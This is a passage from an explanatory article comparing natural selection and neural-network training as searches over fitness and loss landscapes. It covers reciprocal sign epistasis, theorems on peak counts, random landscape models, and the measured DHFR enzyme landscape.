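# Global optima and local traps in evolution and machine learning

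## What it means for selection or training to get stuck

Natural selection and the training of neural networks both find good solutions without examining every possible one. Each starts from something that already works to some degree, changes it slightly, and continues from the result. Such a process can stop at a candidate that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists several changes away. Researchers call that candidate a local optimum, and they call the best candidate anywhere the global optimum. People also describe a search as "stuck" when something quite different has stopped it.

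### Two searches side by side

Evolution by natural selection repeats three steps: variation, evaluation and retention. Mutation produces variants of a genotype (the hereditary sequence that a parent passes on), survival and reproduction test them, and the variants that leave more offspring make up more of the next generation. Evolutionary algorithms repeat these steps on a computer, with a programmer's scoring function in place of reproductive success.

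A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Programmers usually train one by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative of it. They choose a loss, a number that measures the network's error, so that lower is better. At each step the computer draws a small random batch of training examples and uses it to estimate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased. It then moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

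new parameters = old parameters − η × estimated gradient

where η is the step size, or learning rate.

| | Mutation and selection | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genotypes in a population | One list of parameters |
| Source of change | Random mutation, plus recombination in sexual species | A step against the estimated gradient |
| Basis of the score | Number of surviving offspring | Loss on a random batch of examples |
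| What persists | Variants that leave more offspring | The new parameters, even if the loss rose |
| Source of noise | Chance in who survives and breeds | Chance in which examples enter the batch |

Evolution and training both move in small steps and use local information. Mutation produces genotypes close to existing ones, and the gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters. Both processes are also partly random, so fitness can fall or loss can rise for a while.

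Evolution and SGD still differ greatly. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while the gradient gives the best local direction for all of a network's parameters in a single calculation. In a network of a billion parameters, only about one thirty-thousandth of a typical random nudge would lie along the gradient (one over the square root of a billion). But SGD has only one candidate, while evolution has a population that can carry different genotypes at the same time. Recombination, the shuffling of parental genes into offspring, can combine two mutations that arose in separate lines or separate two that work well together.

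The likeness is closer than this suggests in sexual populations where selection is weak relative to recombination and fitness does not depend on how common each genotype is. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) explain in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* that selection then moves the population uphill in average fitness at a rate proportional to the gradient. Even then, the change in the frequency of an allele (one of the alternative versions of a gene) is proportional to its current frequency, according to the formula in Frank's (2011) *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem*, so an allele that no individual carries stays absent however steep the slope.

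### The vocabulary of landscapes

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness value to every genotype or candidate solution and defines which ones are neighbours. Genotypes are usually neighbours if they differ at exactly one position, or locus. A sequence of *L* positions with *a* possible alleles at each therefore has (*a* − 1)*L* neighbours (Pahujani and Krug, 2025, *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*). For a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long, local information covers only 3,000 neighbours out of roughly 10^602 possible sequences.

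A local optimum is a candidate better than all its neighbours. It is a peak on a fitness surface, where higher is better, and a minimum on a loss surface, where lower is better. Network parameters vary continuously, so the neighbours of a point are all the points within some small distance of it. A smooth surface can also have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, so a search that reaches one can still improve.

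In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) define an adaptive walk as a series of single mutations, each of which raises fitness. A random adaptive walk is equally likely to step to any fitter neighbour, while a greedy walk always steps to the fittest. These walks describe evolution under strong selection and weak mutation. Mutations are then so rare that each spreads through the population or dies out before the next appears, and harmful ones never spread. At almost any moment all individuals have the same genotype, so a single point on the landscape can represent the whole population.

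The adaptive basin of a peak is the set of genotypes that can reach it through improving steps alone. Basins can overlap because a genotype may have improving paths to more than one peak. The overlap can be considerable in real sequences. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, a 2026 study of DNA sites that regulatory proteins bind, found that non-peak genotypes could reach on average about 30% of the high peaks in their landscape.

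### A trap made of two mutations

The smallest landscape with a trap in it has two loci. Let the first carry allele a or A and the second b or B, and let the four genotypes have these fitnesses:

| Genotype | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.10 |

AB is the global optimum, 10% fitter than ab. A large population of ab individuals nevertheless stays where it is. Its only neighbours are Ab and aB, and both are worse. Suppose that 1,000 individuals in an asexual population carry aB. Relative to ab their number shrinks by a factor of 0.96 each generation, which leaves about 17 after 100 generations. Carriers of Ab would be down to about 6. Under strong selection and weak mutation either line dies out before a second mutation can turn it into AB. (A small population may lose fitness by chance, and a very large one may produce the second mutation in time,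 but both are escapes from the trap and both take time.)

The trap exists because mutations A and B are each harmful alone but helpful when the other is present. Geneticists use the word epistasis whenever a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. They call this case, in which each mutation determines whether the other is harmful or helpful, reciprocal sign epistasis.

Sex does not necessarily help. Suppose a few AB individuals appear in an ab population and the two genes recombine freely. Nearly all their mates are ab, and half the offspring of these pairings inherit one of the inferior combinations, Ab or aB. The number of AB individuals is therefore multiplied by 1.10 × 0.5 = 0.55 each generation, and the type disappears. AB can become more common when it is rare only if recombination separates the two genes in fewer than about 9% of offspring.

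Nor would a gradient help. The four fitnesses are the corners of a smooth surface:

W(x, y) = 1 − 0.05x − 0.04y + 0.19xy

Let x and y be two parameters that range from 0 to 1, and let W be a score to raise. At x = y = 0, which corresponds to ab, the slopes of W in x and y are −0.05 and −0.04, so a method that follows the gradient stays there too. The whole advantage of AB comes from the xy term, which adds nothing to either slope at this corner.

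The surface can also describe a sexual population whose genes combine at random, with x and y as the frequencies of A and B and W as the population's mean fitness. The pass between the two peaks is a saddle point at x = 0.21 and y = 0.26, where W is about 0.989. A population in which both alleles are more common than that will climb to AB by selection alone. The barrier is only about 0.011 deep, compared with 0.04 on the route between genotypes that loses the least fitness. Coyne and colleagues point out that averaging over a mixed population always gives a smoother surface than the one for individuals. They add that Sewall Wright, the American geneticist who introduced the landscape, used both versions, apparently without realizing how different they are.

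Their own two-locus example has much deeper valleys. Two coat colours each hide an animal from predators, with net fitnesses of 1 and 0.8, while the intermediate combinations are conspicuous and have fitnesses of 0.4 and 0.2. Once a population has settled on the less fit camouflaged type, selection alone cannot take it to the fitter one.

### What "steep" can mean

The phrase "a steep local optimum" can refer to any of three properties that can vary independently. Barrier depth is how far fitness must fall, or loss must rise, along the easiest path out. Steepness is how quickly fitness falls or loss rises near the optimum, which for a smooth loss is the curvature at the minimum. Basin width is how far away a search can start and still end up at the optimum.

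The sharpness of a minimum indicates little about how hard it is to leave. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises by about ½kd² at distance d, where k is the curvature. If this shape continues out to a rim at distance w, the barrier is ½kw² high. A minimum with k = 100 and w = 0.1 then has a barrier of 0.5, and so does one with k = 1 and w = 1, which has a hundredth of the curvature and is ten times as wide. A third minimum, with k = 100 and w = 0.01, is as sharp as the first, but its barrier is only 0.005.

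The two-locus landscape is too small to separate depth from steepness, because the first step out of ab is also the top of the barrier. It does show that depth depends on direction, since leaving ab requires a fitness drop of 0.04 and going back from AB requires a drop of 0.14. It also shows that basin width depends on the rule of movement. Both intermediates are in the adaptive basin of ab because each has an improving step back to it, but a greedy walk from either goes to AB.

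Published definitions can blur the distinction further. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed a model in which fitness declines with distance from one ideal set of traits. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a single parameter of that model as setting both the rate of decline and the width of the peak. This description is reasonable for the shape of the summit. But the model has only one peak, so its basin covers the entire space and there is no barrier, however sharp the summit is.

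The properties that matter depend on the search. Coyne and colleagues conclude that how often chance carries populations from peak to peak depends mainly on valley depth. For SGD, curvature relative to the learning rate also matters.

### Four ways to stop short

A search can fail to reach the best solution for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

- It is on a local peak. Every neighbour is worse, as at ab, and the search must accept a loss or make a larger jump.
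- It is on a plateau, where neighbours are equally good and the score offers no guidance. Srivastava and colleagues use the term neutral component for a connected set of genotypes that all produce the same phenotype, meaning the same observable traits. A population can wander across such a set by chance and may find an improvement at its edge.
- The improving path is too long to finish. Some neighbour is always better, but the steps outnumber the generations or the computing budget. Routes need not be direct: Pahujani and Krug illustrate that two genotypes three mutations apart can have a path of seven steps between them, and with L two-allele loci a path that never revisits a genotype can have as many as 2^L − 1 steps.
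- The behaviour of others holds it in place. Coyne and colleagues mention Müllerian mimicry, in which distasteful species share a warning pattern. Predators have learned to avoid the common pattern, so they attack the bearer of a rare one, even if the rare one would protect everybody better once it was common. Here the fitness of each pattern changes with its frequency, and no fixed landscape describes the situation.

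A search that reaches the optimum of the wrong score belongs in none of these groups, because it has found the best solution by the score it was optimizing. If a programmer wants a network to be accurate but trains it on a loss that also rewards something else, reducing the loss further will not correct the mismatch.

Using a poor proxy for fitness can make evolution look stuck when it was not. Pahujani and Krug recount a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan coronavirus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The experimenters used the protein's affinity for its receptor on human cells as a stand-in for fitness. None of the 15! direct orders of mutation, about 1.3 trillion, raised affinity at every step, yet Omicron evolved. The experimenters attributed its spread to immune evasion, which would make affinity a poor proxy for fitness. The valley they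 measured in affinity was real, but it may never have been an obstacle to the virus.

### Wright and Fisher

Biologists have argued over how common traps are since Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. He expected it to be rugged, with many local peaks, and thought the central problem of evolution was how "the species may continually find its way from lower to higher peaks" (quoted by Coyne and colleagues). His answer was the shifting balance theory, in which a species divides into small local populations. Drift, the chance fluctuation of gene frequencies, carries some of these populations down across a valley, and selection takes them up the far side. The fitter populations then spread their genes through the species. Coyne and colleagues accept that separate peaks exist but find little evidence that populations move between them by temporarily losing fitness.

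Fisher had two objections. The better-known one is geometric. In one dimension a point needs to satisfy a single inequality to be a maximum, but in many dimensions it must satisfy one for every direction, so most candidates for a peak should turn out to be saddles. A population would then nearly always have some way up. The other objection concerned drift, which Frank argues was the main dispute between Fisher and Wright. In 1950 Fisher and E. B. Ford pointed to year-to-year changes in gene frequencies in a wild population that were too big to be accidents of sampling, and attributed them to selection that varied with the environment. If large populations fluctuate as well, Wright's small isolated groups have no special advantage.

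Frank shows that Fisher denied that selection simply keeps raising average fitness, although textbooks often say he believed it. Fisher's fundamental theorem concerns only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes while the environment, including other individuals' genes, stays fixed. Competitors also improve, and Fisher expected their progress to cancel most of the gain.

His argument from geometry leaves out the number of candidate peaks. As dimensions are added, that number may grow faster than each candidate's chance of being a true peak falls. Pahujani and Krug show that when every genotype has an independent random fitness, any given genotype is almost never a peak, yet the landscape has an enormous number of peaks. In nature, however, neighbouring genotypes tend to have similar fitness, and environments change. Coyne and colleagues note that a follower of Fisher could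 reply that either fact may turn an apparent peak into a ridge that selection can climb.

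## How interactions between mutations create local peaks

Whether a landscape has one peak or many depends on how the effects of mutations combine. In the simplest case each mutation adds a fixed amount to fitness, whatever else the genotype carries:

g = a₁σ₁ + a₂σ₂ + … + a_Lσ_L

where σᵢ is 1 if mutation i is present and 0 if it is absent, and aᵢ is its effect. The only peak is then the genotype with every helpful mutation and no harmful one. A genotype that lacks d helpful mutations can gain them in any order, so it has d! direct routes to the peak: 120 for five mutations and more than 3.6 million for ten. The endpoint is predictable, although the route is not.

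Even on this landscape, few pairs of randomly picked genotypes have an improving path from one to the other. Krug and Oros show in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) that the chance of such a path is only 2^−d if the genotypes differ at d two-state loci, because all d changes must be improvements. But any process that accepts helpful mutations and rejects harmful ones still ends at the peak.

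### From epistasis to a second peak

For two mutations, the usual measure of epistasis is the gap between the double mutant's fitness and the fitness that simple addition would predict:

ε = g(AB) + g(ab) − g(Ab) − g(aB)

In the two-locus trap of the previous section, ε is 0.19, the coefficient of the xy term. A trap depends on whether a mutation changes from helpful to harmful, and the size of ε is not enough to tell us that.

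| Type of interaction | ab | Ab | aB | AB | ε | Improving orders from ab to AB | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Magnitude epistasis | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.06 | −0.03 | 2 | 1 |
| Simple sign epistasis | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0 | 2 |

Under magnitude epistasis, both mutations always help, but how much each helps depends on whether the other is present. Under simple sign epistasis, one mutation (B in the table) helps only when the other is already present, so only the path that starts with A is open. Only reciprocal sign epistasis, in the last row, has a second peak. It can also take the opposite form, in which each mutation helps alone but the two are harmful together, so the peaks are Ab and aB. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently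 Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) reports a case between adaptive mutations that had arisen often in evolution experiments.

*Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes a simple mechanism that can produce these reversals, in which fitness is highest when a protein's activity is at an intermediate level. One mutation raises the activity and another lowers it, and each halves fitness on its own. Together they cancel out and restore maximum fitness. Biologists have observed sign epistasis between araA and araB, two genes in the pathway bacteria use to process the sugar arabinose. Pathways of this kind commonly have an intermediate optimum.

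### What the theorems guarantee

Frank Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. A short argument shows why, provided that no two genotypes have exactly the same fitness. Of all routes between two peaks, take the one whose lowest genotype is as fit as possible, and call that lowest genotype g. The genotypes just before and just after g on the route, h and k, are both fitter than g. Suppose they differ from g at two different loci. A fourth genotype, m, carries both changes, and the route could go through m instead of g. If m were fitter than g, that detour would be a better route than the best one, which is impossible. So m is also less fit than h and k, and the four genotypes form a square with two high corners diagonally opposite each other. That is reciprocal sign epistasis. (If h and k differed from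 g at the same locus, they would be neighbours, and the route could skip g altogether.)

By the same reasoning, a landscape with n peaks must have at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis. If a flood covered the landscape and slowly drained, each peak would first appear as an island. Connecting n islands into one piece of land takes at least n − 1 joins, and every join happens at a square with reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) established this minimum in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* with discrete Morse theory, which relates the peaks of a surface to its passes.

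With L two-state loci, at most half of all genotypes, or 2^(L−1), can be peaks, because two neighbours cannot both be peaks. Reaching that limit requires interactions among three or more loci. According to *Higher order epistasis and fitness peaks (2017)*, pairwise interactions alone allow at most three peaks with three loci, where the limit is four, and six with four loci, where the limit is eight.

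The converse of Poelwijk's theorem is false. A third mutation, C, can open a way around the trap:

| | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| With C | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

The top row is the same trap as before, with reciprocal sign epistasis. But a population at ab can now gain C (fitness 1.02), then A (1.04), then B (1.06), and finally lose C (1.10). This route takes four steps instead of two, and the landscape of eight genotypes has a single peak. Biologists call such a route an extra-dimensional bypass.

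Bypasses can leave a landscape with only one peak even when reciprocal sign epistasis is very common. Srivastava and colleagues point out that results by Manda Riehl and colleagues (2022) allow this in a landscape with very many loci, even if almost every pair of loci shows such epistasis in any genetic background. They also cite a proof by Kristina Crona and colleagues (2013) that a landscape with reciprocal but no other sign epistasis has at least two peaks. This result does not apply to the example with C, because C is helpful beside ab and harmful beside AB. Dmitry Ivankov and Evgenii Zorin showed in 2026 that a landscape with neutral mutations can have several peaks without any sign epistasis between single mutations, although a version of the reciprocal kind reappears if one treats several mutations as a unit.

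The number of mutation pairs with reciprocal sign epistasis is a poor guide to how hard a landscape is to climb. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, generated artificial landscapes and then deleted half of the genotypes. The share of reciprocal sign epistasis barely changed, from 0.189 to 0.177, while their measure of access to the global optimum fell from 0.67 to 0.32. Deleting genotypes removes indirect routes to the optimum, so an experiment that tests only some combinations of mutations can appear to show a trap where the full landscape has none.

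### Counting peaks on a random landscape

To predict how many peaks a fitness landscape has, theorists need a rule for assigning fitness to genotypes. The House-of-Cards model uses a crude rule that gives every genotype an independent random fitness, so a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's. Pahujani and Krug call this idea biologically bizarre, but the model serves as a benchmark for maximum disorder, and its expected number of peaks is easy to calculate.

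Take a genotype with L sites and a possible states at each. Together with its (a − 1)L neighbours it forms a group of (a − 1)L + 1 genotypes with independent random fitnesses. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that the original genotype is a peak is

P(peak) = 1 / ((a − 1)L + 1)

Multiplying by the number of genotypes, a^L, gives the expected number of peaks. Nine DNA sites have 4^9 = 262,144 genotypes with 27 neighbours each, so the model predicts 262,144/28, or about 9,360 peaks. (Biologists have measured nearly all the genotypes of one bacterial landscape of this size.) Pahujani and Krug's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of only about 63.

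| DNA sites | Neighbours | Share of genotypes that are peaks | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 in 10 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 27 | 1 in 28 | about 9,360 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 in 61 | about 18 billion |
| 100 | 300 | 1 in 301 | about 5 × 10^57 |

The table quantifies the gap in Fisher's geometric argument. Each new site multiplies the number of genotypes by four, while the share that are peaks falls only slowly. It falls slowly because Fisher's inequalities are not independent. A genotype in the nine-site landscape has 27 neighbours, and its own fitness enters all 27 comparisons. One that is fitter than 99% of the landscape has a 0.99^27, or about 76%, chance of being fitter than all its neighbours. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, only about one genotype in 134 million would be a peak, and the landscape would rarely have any besides the global one.

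Local peaks on a random landscape are therefore usually high. With nine DNA sites, the average peak is fitter than about 97% of genotypes, and this figure rises with the number of neighbours. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) extends the argument to landscapes with plateaus by assigning a random fitness to each phenotype, so that all genotypes in a connected set with the same phenotype have the same fitness. If mutations from such a set lead to E other phenotypes, the set is a peak with probability 1/(E + 1). Sets that border many other phenotypes are therefore seldom peaks, but those that are tend to be high.

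### Why many peaks can still be within reach

Even in a landscape with thousands of peaks, a typical low-fitness genotype has improving paths to most of them, because the peaks' adaptive basins overlap heavily. With four states per site and long sequences, an average basin contains about 52.8% of all genotypes, a figure that Srivastava and colleagues take from a 2026 preprint by Daniel Oros and Joachim Krug.

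Direct paths cannot account for this. If two genotypes differ at ℓ sites and by β in fitness rank (scaled from 0 to 1 across all genotypes), a direct path between them passes through ℓ − 1 intermediate genotypes. These all lie between the endpoints in fitness with probability β^(ℓ−1), and if they do, they come in rising order with probability 1/(ℓ − 1)!. The ℓ mutations can occur in ℓ! orders, so the expected number of improving direct paths is ℓβ^(ℓ−1). For a rank gap of 0.9 and 100 differences, this is about 0.003.

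Detours make it more likely that some path rises at every step. Any one longer path is less likely to do so, but reversed mutations and visits to third or fourth states increase the number of possible paths far faster than the odds fall. In long sequences, these rising paths appear abruptly once the gap in rank between the start and the end passes a threshold. Two random sequences with four states per site differ at about three-quarters of their sites, and the equation in Krug and Oros gives a threshold of 0.472 for them. Peaks lie close to the top of the ranking, so roughly the lowest 52.8% of genotypes are far enough below a peak to reach it. The detours needed are moderate. Between sequences that differ at every site, the typical path at the threshold is 1.83 times as long as the direct one.

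The number of states per site matters a great deal. With two states, the same equation gives a basin of about 28%. Which states can mutate into which also matters. If three states form a line, as when a gene's copy number changes by one at a time, Krug and Oros report that there are no long improving paths from one extreme to the other, whatever the difference in fitness.

### Fewer peaks and fewer paths

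Real landscapes are smoother than the House-of-Cards model, but the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed with colleagues in the 1980s, shows that this may not make the summit easier to reach. Fitness in the NK model is a sum of random contributions, each of which depends on the state of one locus and K others. The landscape is additive when K = 0 and a House of Cards when K = L − 1.

Suppose 20 two-state loci form ten separate pairs, and each of a pair's four combinations makes a random contribution to fitness. A pair has two peaks with probability 1/3 and one peak otherwise, so it has 4/3 peaks on average. Multiplying across the ten pairs gives an average of (4/3)^10, or about 18, peaks for the whole landscape. A House of Cards landscape on the same loci has roughly 50,000 on average.

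From the genotype that differs from the global optimum at every locus, a path to the optimum exists only if every pair of loci is open. Each pair is blocked with probability 1/3, so all ten are open with probability (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. With 100 loci the chance is below two in a billion, whereas in House-of-Cards landscapes with two states per locus it approaches about 12% as the number of loci grows. Sparse interactions remove most of the peaks, but they also remove detours around a blocked pair, because no other locus affects that pair's contribution.

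In the 20-locus example, the average number of paths is about 2.4 × 10^15, even though few landscapes have any. The average is so high because the few landscapes in which every pair is open allow a huge number of ways to interleave the steps. Krug and Oros explain that improving paths across the whole landscape also vanish under the other common ways of choosing interaction partners, such as adjacent loci on a ring or partners picked at random.

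The Rough Mount Fuji model smooths a random landscape differently. It adds a steady slope towards one reference genotype:

fitness = random term − c × (number of differences from the reference)

As c grows, the number of peaks falls, and in this model access improves too. Peter Hegarty and Anders Martinsson proved in 2014 that for any c above zero, an improving direct path from the opposite genotype to the reference becomes almost certain to exist as sequences lengthen. The random terms block most orders of mutation, but some of the L! possible orders avoid every large setback. Both models have fewer peaks than a House of Cards, so the number of peaks cannot explain why only one of them keeps its long paths.

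Landscapes with universal negative epistasis can have many peaks, yet a population can reach any of them from either the genotype with no mutations or the one with all of them, gaining fitness at every step. In these landscapes, any set of mutations raises fitness less, or lowers it more, in a genotype that already carries extra ones. Each of a peak's mutations helps at the peak, since removing it there lowers fitness. It must help at least as much in a genotype that has only some of the peak's mutations, so a population can add the missing ones in any order and gain fitness each time. A genotype with all the peak's mutations and some surplus ones can likewise drop the surplus in any order.

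With L = 20 two-state loci, such a landscape can have up to 184,756 peaks. The basin of a peak with n mutations contains at least 2^n + 2^(L−n) − 2 genotypes. For n = 5, this minimum is 32,798, or about 3% of the landscape. For n = 10, it is only 2,046, but Pahujani and Krug report that basins in exploratory simulations are often much larger.

The protein with an intermediate optimum shows how this kind of access can arise. If mutations have additive effects on one trait, and fitness rises to a single best value of the trait and then falls, the routes exist for every peak. (It is enough to label the states at each locus so that 1 always means more of the trait.) The same mechanism can thus create local peaks and keep them accessible. According to Pahujani and Krug, it is unknown how many natural landscapes meet the condition. Experiments often find that helpful mutations yield diminishing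 returns, but universal negative epistasis is stricter because it must hold for every combination and every background.

### From possible paths to likely outcomes

An improving path to a peak shows only that a population could reach it. The population may take another path, or the path may be too long to finish. The ten-pair landscape illustrates the first problem. On average, about 42% of its genotypes have some improving path to the global optimum, but a random adaptive walk from a random start gets there only 16% of the time, because in each pair with two peaks, half of all walks end at the wrong one. Even so, on average more than eight of the ten pairs end in their best state.

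Adding paths can lower the chance of reaching the global peak. Srivastava and two colleagues found in 2023 that in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, having more states per site created more improving paths to the global peak, but these made up a smaller fraction of all available paths. A 2025 study by Y. Li and Jianzhi Zhang concluded that higher peaks generally have larger basins, but that this alone does not make populations likely to reach them.

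Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to score a landscape by where populations end up. Their measure, navigational ruggedness, is

R_N = 1 − Σ P_reach(peak) × f_rel(peak)

The sum runs over all peaks. P_reach is the probability that a population ends at a given peak under a stated rule of movement, and f_rel is the peak's fitness divided by the fitness of the global peak. R_N is the average shortfall in final fitness, and it is zero if every population reaches the global optimum.

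The two-locus trap shows why R_N can be compared between landscapes only if they share both the rule of movement and the fitness scale. Srivastava and colleagues rescale fitness in most of their model landscapes so that the worst genotype has 0 and the best has 1. On that scale, ab has a fitness of 0.33. Random walks from random starts end at ab half the time, which gives an R_N of 0.33, while greedy walks end there a quarter of the time, which gives 0.17. Without rescaling, ab has 91% of the fitness of AB, and R_N for random walks falls to 0.045.

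Srivastava and colleagues tested the measure on model landscapes of 256 genotypes, running 5,000 random walks on each. In House-of-Cards landscapes, the average height of the peaks predicted R_N closely, with a correlation of about 0.95. In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, the correlation was only 0.4 to 0.65, and walks ended higher than the average peak height would suggest because the slope leads them towards the highest peak. In most of the models, the number of peaks and the share of genotypes outside the global peak's basin predicted R_N only weakly. The researchers also built a landscape in which many low peaks had large basins, and walks on it ended lower than the average peak height would suggest.

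## How often evolution reaches the high peaks in measured landscapes

High peaks can be easy or hard to reach in a model, depending on how it assigns fitness, so finding out how often evolution reaches them requires measurements. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues took five mutations in a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics, and measured the resistance that each of the 32 possible combinations gives. A bacterium with none of the five can acquire them in 120 orders. Resistance rises at every step in only 18 of those orders, whereas it would do so in all 120 if the mutations' effects simply added up.

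Selection can therefore build the five-fold mutant, but through only 15% of the direct routes. The researchers started from a combination they already knew to be highly resistant and asked how bacteria could have reached it, so the experiment could not show how often evolution gets trapped. To learn where populations end up without choosing the endpoint in advance, researchers need to measure every combination of mutations at several sites, including the useless ones.

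### A quarter of a million versions of one enzyme

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured the fitness of nearly every possible sequence of nine neighbouring DNA letters in one *E. coli* gene. The gene encodes dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an essential enzyme, which the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The nine letters specify three of the enzyme's amino acids, at positions 26 to 28, where resistance mutations often arise. The researchers used CRISPR gene editing to write all 4^9 = 262,144 possible sequences into the bacterial chromosome and obtained fitness values for 261,382 of them.

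Bacteria whose enzyme didn't work would have been lost before the test began, so the team gave every cell a second, unrelated enzyme that does the same job and can be switched on and off. They then switched off this second enzyme, grew the whole collection in six parallel cultures at a dose of trimethoprim that halves growth, and sequenced the DNA before and after. Fitter variants make up a larger share of the culture by the end. To check the fitness estimates, the team grew 30 variants separately, and their growth rates matched the estimates almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.993).

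About 93% of the variants have an enzyme that does not work. The team removed those with no working neighbour and analysed the largest connected piece of the rest, which contains 135,178 genotypes. It has 514 peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the ordinary, or wild-type, enzyme. Another 74 are high peaks, which make bacteria at least a hundred times as resistant as the wild type.

Papkou and colleagues simulated a million adaptive walks from random genotypes. The probability that a new mutation spread depended on its fitness gain and on the size of *E. coli* populations. Although high peaks are 14% of all peaks, 76.5% of the walks ended at one, after 5.6 mutations on average. Adaptive walks leave out competition between lineages, so the team also simulated 2,600 populations individual by individual for 100,000 generations. Of these populations, 73.1% reached a high peak, typically in about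 5,000 generations.

### Why the high peaks are easy to find

Long detours make the peaks accessible in House-of-Cards landscapes, where fitness is random, but detours matter much less in DHFR. There, the shortest improving path from a genotype to a high peak it can reach averages 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 for the shortest path of any kind. Of the shortest paths that are five mutations long, 21% gain fitness at every step, a little more than in the beta-lactamase. The share falls to 1% at nine mutations, but nine mutations can occur in as many as 362,880 orders, so thousands of improving paths may remain.

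The average genotype has about 1,200 shortest improving paths to high peaks and only two to low ones. A typical high peak can be reached from 69% of the landscape, and a typical low peak from just 28 genotypes.

Much of this is due to position 27. All 74 high peaks have either aspartate or glutamate there. These amino acids are chemically similar, and their codons (the three-letter DNA words for them) differ only in the last letter, so one mutation can turn one into the other. In 78% of the walks that reached a high peak, the population first acquired one of these two amino acids and then improved the other positions. Because the same early steps lead to many high peaks, the basins of any two share about 90% of their genotypes. Of all genotypes, 47.5% have an improving path to all 74 high peaks.

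The same overlap makes the exact endpoint unpredictable. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 starting genotypes, the walks from a single start typically ended at about 30 different high peaks. On average, 36% of them ended at the most frequently reached peak. Two identical populations can evolve to different sequences just because different mutations happen to come first, even when the populations are so large that chance losses of fitness hardly matter.

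Whether a walk reaches *some* high peak is much more predictable. From 21% of the starting genotypes, none of the 1,000 walks reached one. Since 76.5% of all walks succeed, nearly every walk from the remaining genotypes must succeed, so the starting genotype determines most failures. A third group of peaks, with cysteine at position 27, shows how this can happen, since their basins share less than 2% of their genotypes with the basins of the high peaks.

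### Whether DHFR is typical

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got 76.4%. They questioned what this figure meant, because one landscape cannot show whether 76% is unusual, and nobody had worked out what percentage to expect for a landscape of that size and roughness.

They also found that the number of peaks depends heavily on whether dead variants are included. With all 261,382 measured genotypes, the DHFR landscape has 4,055 peaks instead of 514. Removing a genotype cannot stop another from being a peak, so at least 3,541 of the 4,055 must be among the genotypes that Papkou's team removed, of which only ten have a working enzyme. The extra peaks are therefore almost all dead variants whose measured fitness was slightly above that of the dead variants around them. At least 2.8% of the removed genotypes are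 peaks, not far below the 3.6% that purely random values would produce, so many of these peaks are probably measurement noise.

The choice of landscape also affects which peaks count as high. To compare landscapes, Li and Zhang defined high peaks as the top 14% of all peaks. In the full DHFR landscape that is 567 peaks, and 69.1% of walks reached one. But at most 524 peaks in this landscape can have a working enzyme (the 514, plus the ten deleted genotypes if all of them were peaks), so the top 14% must include at least 43 dead variants. The smaller landscape is therefore the better guide to how often evolution finds a good enzyme.

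Li and Zhang then ran the same simulation on five other landscapes that earlier experiments had mapped:

- a sequence in *E. coli* that helps ribosomes start making a protein
- a yeast gene for transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to the ribosome
- the part of the Omicron spike protein that binds human cells
- a sea anemone's fluorescent protein
- a bacterial protein that binds antibodies

Across the six landscapes, the chance that a walk ended in the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. The lowest figure, for the fluorescent protein, is only slightly better than the roughly 25% expected if every genotype had an independent random fitness.

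The researchers also built artificial Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, which combine a steady slope with random variation, and matched them to the measured ones in size and share of peaks. The measured landscapes were generally no easier to climb than the artificial ones, and some were harder. DHFR's success rate, though high, is therefore no higher than a simple model with the same number of peaks would predict.

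Papkou and colleagues wrote that the DHFR landscape has about as many peaks as a maximally rugged one. They based this on the 18,029 working variants, assuming that one in 28 would be a peak, as on a random landscape. Li and Zhang object that a working variant surrounded by many dead ones has a far higher chance than that of being a peak. When they shuffled the fitness values among the working variants only, the landscape had 1,487 peaks on average, nearly three times the real number. When they shuffled all the values, it had 5,913. Their objection seems right, and it makes "rugged yet easily navigable" much less paradoxical, because the landscape has many peaks but is much smoother than a random one.

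### Why bigger basins are not enough

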